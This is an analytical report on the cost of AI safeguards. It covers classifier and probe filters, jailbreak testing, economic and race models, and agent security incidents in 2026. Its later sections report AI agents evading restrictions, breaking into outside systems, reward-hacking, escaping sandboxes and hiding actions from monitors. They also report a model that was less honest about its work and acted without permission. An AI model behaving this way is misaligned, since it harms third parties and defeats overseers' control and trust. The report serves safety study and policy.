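To compare the two designs, the researchers counted high-risk vulnerabilities. These are methods that get answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. Testers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the old design and 2 in 226,000 on the new one, less than half the rate per attempt.

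### A cheap first stage

The next change was to run the expensive classifier only on suspicious conversations. A cheaper classifier reads everything and passes on whatever it flags. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, give the cost per conversation as

$$C = C_1 + f\,C_2$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are the costs of the first and second stages and $f$ is the fraction of conversations that the first stage passes on. In the redesigned system, the first stage cost about a third as much as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. The total was therefore $0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43$ of the cost of running the second stage on everything.

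Many false alarms are acceptable in the first stage because the second stage makes the final decision. Few people would tolerate the system if the first stage itself refused the 10% of conversations it flags.

This system used 5.4 times less compute than the original exchange classifier, but only part of the saving came from the two-stage design. Newer models and better software had already cut the compute used by the second-stage classifier by a factor of about three. The two-stage design accounts for the remaining factor of 1.8, somewhat less than the 2.3 that the rounded figures above would give.

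The first stage now accounted for 77% of the total cost ($0.33/0.43 = 0.77$). The total could not have fallen below 0.33 even if the first stage had passed nothing on, so any large further saving had to come from a cheaper first stage.

### Probes that reuse the model's activations

The researchers turned to linear probes, which had already done better than sparse autoencoders at detecting harmful requests and which reuse the guarded model's own activations. After each token $t$, the probe calculates

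$$z_t = w \cdot h_t + b_0, \qquad p_t = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z_t}}$$

where $h_t$ is the list of the model's activations at that token, $w$ a list of learned weights and $b_0$ a learned constant. The second equation turns the score $z_t$ into a probability that the conversation is harmful. A score of 0 means 50%, 2 means 88% and −2 means 12%.

Cunningham and colleagues used activations from every layer, which worked better than using only some of them. For the earlier model with 8 billion weights, such a probe needs about 262,000 operations per token, roughly 1/60,000 of what the model needs.

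A probe that makes a new prediction at every token also has many chances to be wrong. If each token had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a false alarm, independently of the others, about 10% of harmless 1,000-token replies would set one off. The researchers therefore trained the probe on the average score of the latest $M$ tokens:

$$\bar{z}_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} z_{t-k}$$

Suppose one odd word scores 8 and the 15 tokens before it score −2 each. The word alone gives a probability of harm above 99.9%, but the average of the 16 scores is −1.4, which gives 20%. A passage that is really about a dangerous subject tends to score highly on many tokens in a row. If 16 tokens score 2 each, their average gives 88%.

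Averaging over too many tokens hides short harmful passages. In earlier tests by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, a probe that averaged over the whole prompt did worse than the smallest separate classifier. The later team got the best results by averaging over windows of about 16 tokens. In use, their probe keeps a running average that gives the most weight to recent tokens, because this requires storing only one number.

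The researchers also changed how much each error counts in training. Each training conversation has a single label, but a harmful conversation may begin in exactly the same way as a harmless one. Ordinary training would push the probe's output towards 50% throughout the shared opening, even though nothing in it is harmful. The researchers instead weighted each position in proportion to $e^{\bar{z}_t}$. A position that scores 3 then counts about 400 times as much as one that scores −3, so the probe incurs almost no penalty for scoring the opening as harmless, but still incurs a heavy one for a confident false alarm.

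On about 7,000 saved conversations from earlier testing, around 1.4% of attacks got past the probe, only slightly more than got past a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifier did. The two tended to make different mistakes, so combining their scores worked better than using either alone.

### The cost of the combined system

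In the final system, a probe checks every conversation and sends about 5.5% of them to a Haiku 4.5 classifier. The decision then depends on a weighted average of the two scores, with the probe's score weighted at 55%. Anthropic tried this system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, starting in December 2025.

The next table compares the four designs. Its third column converts the relative compute figures from Cunningham and colleagues into a share of the guarded model's compute, assuming the old design added 23.7%.

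| Design | Cost relative to old design (%) | Added to the model's compute (%) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Traffic refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and replies | 100 | 23.7 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 35.6 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038 |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 6.6 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036 |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.8 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050 |

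The final system uses about one-fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier. By this conversion, it adds 0.8% to the model's compute, close to the roughly 1% reported in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. At Anthropic's figure, the filter for the service with a billion queries a day would cost about \$100,000 a day, down from \$2.4 million.

The agreement is only approximate. The old design in the table used a smaller model to read replies than the version behind the 23.7% estimate did. Anthropic's 1% figure is also for Claude Opus 4.0, from its line of larger models. The same filter would add a larger percentage to a smaller model's compute, so the overhead on Sonnet 4.5 was probably higher.

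Google has reported similar savings. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tested filters that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The best probes performed about as well as classifiers based on Google's Gemini 2.5 models, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. A probe that referred uncertain cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash made fewer errors than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error margins were wide. Google now uses probes of this kind in Gemini.

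### How much the tests establish

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on Anthropic's final system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work, and no universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that gets detailed answers to all eight questions. This is encouraging, but one vulnerability is too few for a reliable comparison with the old design. At the old design's rate, testers would have found an average of 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Anthropic had also changed the rewards and half of the questions since testing the old design.

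Anthropic designed both the filter and the test, though it paid outsiders to do the testing. Paid testers may miss attacks that a determined attacker would find. These testers found no universal jailbreak in the two-stage system without probes, but experts outside the reward programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Kramár and colleagues report that their own improvements did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the filter.

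If the first-stage probe wrongly passes a conversation as harmless, the second-stage classifier never checks it, so an attacker needs to fool only the probe, which is the simpler of the two. If the probe catches 95% of harmful conversations and the classifier recognises 90% of those, the system stops about 86% of all harmful conversations.

How little compute the filter needs also depends on the subject. Anthropic's tests covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which few users ask about. Requests for help with cyberattacks are harder to separate from ordinary work, because they resemble legitimate security research and everyday programming. The probe uses almost no compute, so the total is nearly proportional to the share of conversations it passes on. If a broader filter passed on 20% instead of 5.5%, it would need about 3.6 times as much compute.

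Filters can also fail on kinds of input they weren't trained on. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts often failed on long ones, and that training on long prompts would have cost more than ten times as much. They got better results by changing the probe's design. One of their designs averages scores over ten tokens at a time and uses the highest average in the prompt.

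Every new model needs its own probe because its activations differ, but training one takes little compute. A more basic limit is that a filter protects only the copies of a model that the developer runs, since anyone who has the weights can run the model without it.

### Wrongly refused users

Anthropic describes the fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop. Most of that drop probably did not come from the redesign. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the old design and set it to flag less readily, it refused only 0.073% of traffic. The final system refuses about a third less than that.

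The final system also refuses slightly more queries than the two-stage system without probes. If that difference is real and not due to changes in traffic, then each day the service with a billion daily queries would save about \$580,000 by switching to probes and refuse 140,000 more queries, a saving of roughly \$4 per additional refusal. The harm to the user could far exceed \$4 if the refused question was about a patient's medicine, though it would be less than that for a refused joke about chemistry.

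Average refusal rates also hide higher rates among users who ask about certain subjects. The 2025 filter that refused 0.38% of traffic overall blocked an additional 3.4% of users' conversations about chemistry. It wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in one standard test and 26% in a much harder one. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes, so a developer can reduce wrongful refusals by using more compute.

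Anthropic chose much stricter filters for Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026. When these filters flag a request, a less capable model answers it. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* found that even the question "What is protein?" triggered the switch. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Updates Claude Fable 5 Biology Safeguards*, Anthropic had accepted broad restrictions at launch because misuse of the model in biology could be catastrophic.

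In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that reduced these switches by about 85% in the company's own tests. Staff had spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules, with advice from outside experts, and then retrained the classifier. Fable 5 now usually answers questions about symptoms and laboratory results. Requests involving virology, toxicology or molecular design still go to the less capable Opus 5, so some biologists and drug developers can't use Fable 5 for their work.

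## Why developers may put off a costly safety property

Anthropic could add its filters to finished models and later reduce the compute the filters used, but a developer who wants a guarantee like VaultGemma's for an ordinary model has to retrain it. This difference matters for the argument that developers who put efficiency first neglect safety. The precise claim is that these developers will leave out a property if it takes little effort to build in, takes much more to add later, and brings no reward at first.

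That is a prediction about what developers will do, not a judgment about whether leaving the property out is a mistake. Whether it is a mistake can depend on whether we consider the developer or everyone else.

### When deferring is cheaper

Suppose a property costs $B$ to build in and $R$ to retrofit. It proves necessary with probability $p$, and in that case its absence does harm $H$ before the developer can add it. The developer bears a share $s$ of the harm, through lost customers or damages, and other people bear the rest. Deferring is cheaper for the developer when

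$$p(R + sH) < B$$

Take $B = 10$, $R = 40$, $p = 0.2$ and $H = 100$, in millions of dollars. Building the property in costs 10 whatever happens, and deferring has these expected costs:

| Developer's share of harm, $s$ | Cost to the developer | Cost to others | Cheaper for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 20 | Deferring |
| 0.1 | 10 | 18 | Neither |
| 1 | 28 | 0 | Building in |

With $s = 0$, the developer saves 2 by deferring and other people lose 20. The developer has made no error, but the decision is bad for society. If $p$ were only 0.05, deferring would cost 7 in total and would be right for everyone. A developer can also misjudge its own interests. If retrofitting costs 60 instead of the expected 40, deferring costs the developer 12 even if it bears none of the harm.

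The prediction depends heavily on the developer getting no reward for the property. If customers would pay an extra 3 for it, its net cost falls to 7, and the developer builds it in even with $s = 0$.

$B$ has to include the extra cost of every query, which a developer pays even if the property never proves necessary. The claim covers only properties that are cheap to build in, so it excludes OpenAI's weight-sparse models, which need at least 100 times as much compute as ordinary ones. $R$ can also fall while the developer waits, as the cost of Anthropic's filters did. But lowering it takes research, and if every developer waits for another to fund that research, $R$ stays high.

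### Competition between developers

A developer that stops to build in a safety property may also lose customers to a faster rival. If the delay costs it another 20, $B$ rises from 10 to 30 in the example, and deferring becomes cheaper even for a developer that bears all the harm.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models such a race. Each of $n$ teams has a capability $c$, a random number between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a safety level $q$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest $c - q$ finishes first. Its AI system works with probability $q$ and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at $1 - e$, where $e$ is the enmity between teams.

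Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers $q$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$ raises its chance of winning by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning in a rival's place is worth $qe$. But the team had a $1/n$ chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut makes a disaster more likely by $\varepsilon$. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

$$\frac{qe}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad q = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

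If this comes to more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. At this point, called a Nash equilibrium, no team can do better by changing its own choice alone. With $\mu = 1$, the formula gives these results:

| Teams | Enmity | Safety level | Chance of disaster (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 50 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 80 |

In this model, a disaster is as bad for the team that causes it as for its rivals, yet the teams still cut precautions. The deferral rule alone would not predict this.

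More information about the teams' capabilities can make the race more dangerous. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and $\mu = 2$, the chance of disaster is zero when neither team knows either capability, 33% when each knows its own and 42% when both know both. Teams take risks to catch up when they know they are weak, or to stay ahead when they can see a rival close behind.

Some of these results change with the assumptions. If each team knows only its own capability and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 56% to 72% when $\mu = 1$, but lowers it from 3.0% to 1.3% when $\mu = 5$. When $\mu = 5$, only weak teams take risks, and the best of five teams is rarely weak. Armstrong and colleagues also mention refinements they left out, such as levels of enmity that vary between teams.

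The assumption of a single finish line is harder to defend for today's AI industry. Companies release new systems every few months and sell them side by side, so a company that comes second still has customers, and one whose system misbehaves can lose customers. The race model also assumes that precautions always slow a team down. It gives a reason careful developers might cut precautions under pressure, but its percentages are not estimates of real risk.

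### Chips that favour established designs

A developer that puts off an unusual design may find it harder to adopt later, because chips and software will by then be better suited to the usual one. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) uses its title phrase for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

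Her main example is the neural network itself. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were badly suited to multiplying large matrices. Progress came after researchers started using graphics chips designed for video games and animation. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

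Success then made the hardware more specialised. Capsule networks, an image-recognition design meant to handle rotated objects better, ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very poorly on chips built for matrix multiplication. Hooker cites estimates that a new chip costs \$30–80 million and takes two to three years to develop, and that it pays off only if it stays in use for more than three years. Manufacturers therefore build chips for designs that already have customers.

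This can raise both $B$ and $R$ with every year of delay for a safety property that needs different hardware. Weight-sparse models are the clearest case. In 2020 Hooker thought it reasonable to expect the next few generations of chips to handle scattered zeros better. Five years later, OpenAI got modest speedups from these zeros, which suggests that the improvement has been slow. Most other safety properties don't face this obstacle. Adversarial training, private training, refusal training and filters all run on the same chips as ordinary models.

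The theory is also hard to test because, as Hooker acknowledges, nobody can easily find out whether a failed idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Capsule networks, for example, may have failed because the chips suited them poorly or because they were not good enough.

In the Carnegie Council interview *Responsible AI & the Ethical Trade-offs of Large Models, with Sara Hooker* (2024), Hooker argued that little freedom remains to add interpretability by the time a neural network's training ends. Developers train networks to minimise prediction error, and a network can do that without working in a way people can follow. Anthropic's attribution graphs suggest that her view is too pessimistic for single behaviours, though they explain only a small part of a model.

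### What influential papers say they value

The claim also depends on safety properties bringing little reward at first. Much of a researcher's reward comes from publication and citation, so the reasons researchers give for their work are some evidence of what their field rewards.

Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021), in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, studied 100 of the most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion and labelled every sentence, more than 3,500 in all, with the values it presented as desirable. They started from seven ethical principles and user rights, then added other values as they found them.

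| Value or topic | Papers (%) |
|---|---|
| Performance | 96 |
| Generalization to new data or tasks | 89 |
| Efficiency | 84 |
| A societal need, with at least some justification | 15 |
| Possible negative effects | 2 |
| Autonomy, justice or respect for persons | 0 |

In papers that valued efficiency, the word usually meant being able to train larger models or use more data. Only 15% of these papers also valued needing few resources. If developers use the word in the same way, putting efficiency first may not reduce their total compute use, because they use the compute they save to gain more capability. Even at a company with plenty of money, they would then have to choose between using 10% more compute for a safety property and using it for a larger model.

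The share of papers with a corporate author or corporate funding also rose, from 45% in the earlier years to 79% in the later ones. Birhane and colleagues argue that the dominant values suit large technology companies, but the rise alone doesn't show that companies caused researchers to hold those values.

The labels involve judgement. Pairs of readers labelled 40% of the papers independently and agreed 87% of the time. Corrected for chance, their agreement on the values in each paper was moderate, at 0.45 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed more closely on which values were most common overall, and somewhat different labels would hardly close a gap between 84% and zero.

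A paper is an imperfect guide to what its writers care about. Conference papers are short, and researchers fill them with what they expect reviewers to reward. Someone who cares about justice may publish on it elsewhere or leave it out of a paper about faster matrix algorithms. This is less of a problem for a study of incentives than for a study of people's beliefs.

A bigger difficulty is that the ethical values on the list don't match the safety properties that developers trade off against efficiency. Several of the sampled papers are about resisting adversarial attacks, so technical safety problems can earn a researcher many citations, at least when progress on them produces a better score. The zero for justice is therefore weak evidence of how often the field rewards work on robustness or privacy.

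The sample also ends in 2019, before chatbots were widely used and before NeurIPS required statements about the broader impact of research. Updating it by computer is difficult. Birhane and colleagues trained simple programs on their own labels, but most did poorly at recognising values in new sentences. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) extends this kind of study to more of computer science, but it covers only abstracts and leaves the connection between values and citations or funding for later work.

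### Whether late fixes cost more

If adding a safety property later cost no more than building it in from the start, a developer would lose little by waiting. Many people assume adding it later costs far more, partly because software engineers have long believed this about changes to ordinary programs. A well-known chart from 1981 shows the cost of fixing a mistake in a program's requirements rising about 40-fold or more by final testing.

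*Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) traced most citations of this rule to the same few studies from the 1970s. It then tested the rule on 171 commercial software projects from 2006 to 2014, including banking systems, web portals and medical devices. Developers had recorded when each defect entered the program, when it was removed and how long the work took. The table gives the median minutes per defect.

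| Stage at which the defect entered | Found in that stage's own review | Found when combining parts | Found in system test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 13 | 33 | 24 |
| Design | 11 | 17 | 13 |
| Coding | 10 | 14 | 13 |

None of the increases in the table is statistically significant. The study's only significant increase was in the time taken to fix planning mistakes, which rose from 8 minutes during a review of the requirements to 24 minutes when developers were testing individual pieces of code. Fix times varied so much that a doubling could have gone undetected, but a 40-fold rise would have been hard to miss.

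Several features of the projects may have kept late fixes cheap. All the projects used the Team Software Process, a method of planning and review designed to catch mistakes early, and developers removed 44% of the defects before coding began. Most projects were small, with a median team of six people and a median length of 61 days. The records also leave out fixes made after customers received the software, which may involve recalling a product or repairing damage. Menzies and colleagues conclude only that the rule doesn't always hold, and they say it may still apply to the basic architecture of a large system, where an early decision can be too expensive to change.

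The result only partly applies to trained models. A programmer can often correct one function without changing the rest of the program, but a developer who wants to remove the influence of one person's medical record from a language model may have to adjust or retrain the whole network. A quick repair can also damage something else. For example, refusal training can damage reasoning.

But the separate parts that developers build around a model behave more like ordinary software. For example, developers can replace a filter without changing the model's weights. Private training is more like the basic architecture of a large system, because its guarantee depends on how every training step used the data. The software evidence therefore gives no general value for $R$, and developers have to estimate it for each property. The evidence does remove one reason for assuming that $R$ must be large.

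### Audits, fines and liability

Governments can change the developer's decision without making any property cheaper, for example by imposing liability, which raises $s$. In the first example, a law that made the developer pay for just over 10% of the harm would be enough to make it cheaper to build the property in.

Liability works less well for rare disasters, because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose the probability is 0.05, the harm is 1,000 and the company can pay at most 50 in damages. The company's expected cost of deferring is $0.05 \times (40 + 50) = 4.5$, so it defers, although the total expected cost is 52. Victims may also struggle to prove that a missing property caused the harm, which lowers $s$ further.

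A regulator can instead fine a developer for leaving out a required property, whether or not any harm follows. If the fine is $F$ and the regulator detects the omission with probability $d$, deferring is cheaper when

$$p(R + sH) + dF < B$$

With the original numbers, $s = 0$ and a fine of 15, a 10% chance of detection raises the cost of deferring from 8 to 9.5, and the developer still defers. If mandatory audits raise the chance of detection to 50%, the cost becomes 15.5 and the developer builds the property in. The audits have the same effect as raising $s$ from 0.075 to 0.375. Audits help only if the auditor can tell whether the property is present. An auditor can check whether a filter is running, but can't easily confirm that a model has no hidden goal.

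The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose AI models, demand changes and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, so even a 10% chance of the full fine would justify spending up to €60 million to avoid it. The Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, but not to use interpretable designs or differentially private training, so a provider that can satisfy the Commission with a cheap filter has little legal reason to pay for either.

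## Safeguards OpenAI and Anthropic added after incidents in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both had to add safeguards to work already under way, which provides a recent test of the claim about neglect. During tests and training, their AI agents, models that carry out tasks using tools such as a web browser, accessed outside computer systems without authorization. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the most serious case came in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services.

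The missing safeguards were mostly containment, which limits what an agent can reach, and monitoring, which checks what it does. Developers can add both without retraining the model. The downsides of adding them late are therefore mainly engineering work, lost time and any harm done in the meantime.

### OpenAI's first pauses

OpenAI had withdrawn one model from its own staff before the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes this model, which was designed to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models gave up when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. In one test, the model had instructions to post its results only on Slack, the company's messaging service. The public benchmark it was working on called for results to be posted on GitHub, and the model spent an hour getting past its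 restrictions to post them there.

OpenAI's tests before deployment had not revealed this behaviour. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks. It also added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions, which can be unacceptable even when each step looks acceptable. When staff replayed a small set of earlier tasks, the new safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour, and staff judged everything the safeguards missed to be of low severity. OpenAI restored limited access several weeks before it published this account on July 20.

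OpenAI made much broader changes after the Hugging Face incident. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, reports that the company first stopped research runs in which its leading models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Engineers also tightened the isolation of model-written code, separated risky work from the internet, and removed shared services that an intruder might exploit.

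The strictest rules applied to GPT-6 Astra, which was still in development. On August 7, OpenAI had announced that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of cyberattack capability in the model. The company's policy on dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, requires safeguards during development for models at that level.

OpenAI's new monitoring resembles Anthropic's conversation filters. Classifiers check the model's activations at every token and refer suspicious activity to automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and whatever reasoning they can read. If staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.

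This adds roughly 20% to the inference compute being monitored, so $b$ in the earlier formula is about 0.2 for those runs. Anthropic's filters add about 1%. Classifiers that read activations usually need very little compute, so most of OpenAI's 20% probably goes to the investigators, which have far more to read in a long agent task than in a short conversation. OpenAI gave no figure for its other expenses, but wrote that the security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

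The large run restarted on August 28, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), while some smaller experimental runs stayed on hold. OpenAI had also delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen its safeguards. In tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Another test used the hardest tasks from the evaluation involved in the Hugging Face incident and gave the model an opportunity to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to attack them in 56% of tests and Astra in none.

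Astra was more restrained than Sol and also better at finding and exploiting software flaws. One remaining drawback is that the monitors can interrupt users' legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 20, an internal OpenAI model in training gained limited internet access and queried a public chatbot without permission. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that the monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But the run continued for about two and a half hours because an automatic stop that staff expected did not happen.

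OpenAI paused reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models for 11 days, until October 1, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had teams of agents attack its defences. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and ways to escape their sandboxes, the isolated environments in which they run. OpenAI fixed these weaknesses before resuming.

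The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) also describes a pilot review earlier that year by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety. They found several other weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes when they published their findings in October.

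In its September 29 guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI also proposed that developers write a safety case before approving a reinforcement learning run. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. The aviation and nuclear power industries use safety cases, but OpenAI concedes that AI developers will struggle to make theirs as rigorous, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

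Several senior managers would review each case, and any of them could veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. Safety would also count in the performance reviews of the managers responsible for training, so they would personally bear some of the consequences of an incident. A run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a top-priority alert in time, which addresses the kind of failure seen on September 20. By November 18, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the measures the company had introduced. The company had also decided to train its leading models without live internet access, and acknowledged that its new requirements slow releases.

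OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October but cancelled the launch on September 28. According to Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, the model was better than its predecessors at finishing demanding tasks without help, but it was less honest about what it had done and more inclined to proceed without the user's permission.

In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and preventing it from becoming "lazy" and giving up at the first obstacle. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than its predecessor but did worse at staying within its limits. GPT-6 Astra had improved on Sol in both capability and restraint, so one failed candidate is weak evidence that the two must conflict.

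OpenAI described the cancellation as separate from the September pause. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the company hopes to do more reinforcement learning on the same base model. It would then lose the launch and some post-training but keep the pretraining.

### Anthropic's changes before and after July

Anthropic added many of its safeguards in the spring. Its account in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) starts in February, when staff noticed that a model called Mythos Preview was learning to reward-hack, or earn rewards without doing the assigned task. They discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier copy of the model.

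The larger problem was that, by spring, Anthropic was producing training environments, the tasks and simulated settings that developers use for reinforcement learning, "faster than our systems could vet them". Some runs had also accidentally rewarded or penalised the chain of thought, which might teach a model to hide its reasoning from monitors. In April, the company froze all changes to these environments for about a month and rebuilt its review process. It found problems in more than 10% of the environments and fixed those before reinstating them.

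In early April, Anthropic also began a company-wide security effort. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, took some researchers off model training and paused most new product features. Teams had to meet strict criteria before returning to their previous work, and most had done so by early summer. If the engineers spent an average of two months on this, the total was 25 engineer-years. The transfer began almost four months before Anthropic disclosed the incidents, although ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* presents it as a response to them.

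The security effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside organisations. Anthropic had relied largely on each test environment being set up correctly, but in the incidents it disclosed in July, someone had left internet access open by mistake. For most evaluations, it had reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards.

Anthropic then halted external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly halted its own. It built a classifier that blocks an agent's attempt to leave a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers must now block internet access by default, check each sandbox before use and monitor agents continuously. They must also tell the agent in their instructions what it may not do, because telling it that it has no internet access can mislead it if that is false.

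The company also paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. By August 31, both kinds of evaluation and most reinforcement learning had resumed. Some environments stayed closed until staff could review them by hand or finish an updated classifier.

### Whether speed or inexperience left the gaps

One reading of these events is that the companies moved so fast that containment and monitoring fell behind. Another is that they could learn what safeguards they needed only by working with more capable agents.

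Anthropic's remark about its training environments is the most direct evidence that speed was to blame. The company also tested whether faulty environments could cause dangerous behaviour by training a model on 80 real ones that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other organisations' systems and tampered with its own reward. It misbehaved more than it had before this training, and more than several of Anthropic's public models. But training on 80 faulty environments together is much heavier exposure than training on a few that slip through review. Anthropic only suspects that such faults were partly responsible for the real incidents.

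OpenAI already had useful safeguards but had not applied them everywhere. Before August, its monitoring concentrated on the internal deployments and training runs it considered riskiest, and did not cover every run in which a model used tools. The company concluded from later tests that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face incident.

Evaluators can have a good reason to switch off some safeguards during a test. Anthropic's models were running without theirs because evaluators can't measure how well a model attacks systems if it refuses to try. That reason doesn't apply to monitoring, which can stop an agent that leaves the permitted area without making it less capable inside that area.

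The companies also had some warning. In December 2025, OpenAI wrote that any leading model might be misused for cyberattacks. Its *Preparedness Framework* had required safeguards during development since April 2025, but only for models at the Critical level. That threshold was too high to cover the models that caused the Hugging Face incident. Astra, the first model OpenAI placed at that level, was not involved.

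The long-running model, whose persistence OpenAI's existing tests had missed, is the best evidence for the other reading. The agents that attacked the company's defences in September also found previously unknown software flaws. Less capable agents would probably have missed these flaws, as would a developer who had spent the previous year reviewing the same defences with weaker tools.

Inexperience is a less convincing explanation for what happened in July, because OpenAI had seen the long-running model get around restrictions weeks earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that agents in one training run had increasingly learned to probe and exploit their environment. Basic checks could have revealed the open internet connection and the broken automatic stop without a more capable agent. Speed therefore seems the better explanation for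 the missing monitoring and basic checks, and inexperience for the particular flaws that agents found.

None of this shows that either company left out monitoring to save compute, but OpenAI could have lost less output by waiting to add it. With a fixed number of chips, using 20% more compute per task means completing only $1/1.2$, or 83%, as many tasks, so monitoring every run for a year would reduce that year's output by 17%. The two training pauses lasted 25 days in total, or 7% of a year, and did not stop all training. This comparison leaves out the longer delay to the largest run, the engineers' time and the damage to other people. OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorized activity by its agents, and as in the deferral rule, a developer can benefit from waiting if others bear enough of the harm.

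### Pausing while competitors continue

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes how developers' early safety policies included conditions for stopping work when safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic weakened its own commitment to pause in February 2026, two months before it froze its training environments. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The rewritten policy relies more on published goals for security, safeguards, alignment and public policy, which Anthropic sets out in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*.

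The case for the change is that a company without a lead may achieve little by stopping, since its rivals can still release equally dangerous models. The objection is that the commitment now lapses when competition is closest, which is when the race model predicts developers will be most tempted to cut precautions. The company also judges for itself whether its lead is significant, and has a financial interest in the answer.

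Both companies paused work later that year despite competition, though most of the pauses were short and covered only some of the work. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Anthropic has since delayed the pretraining of new leading models by six weeks, which it says was unrelated to any incident. OpenAI said publicly that its own pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it could not know whether other developers applied comparable standards.

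OpenAI now wants shared standards, so that companies that take more precautions don't fall behind. Under its proposal, a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before its models passed each set level of capability. The first level would focus on whether people can still monitor the models. OpenAI finds monitoring harder as models become more capable, and had this difficulty with GPT-6 Astra's chains of thought.

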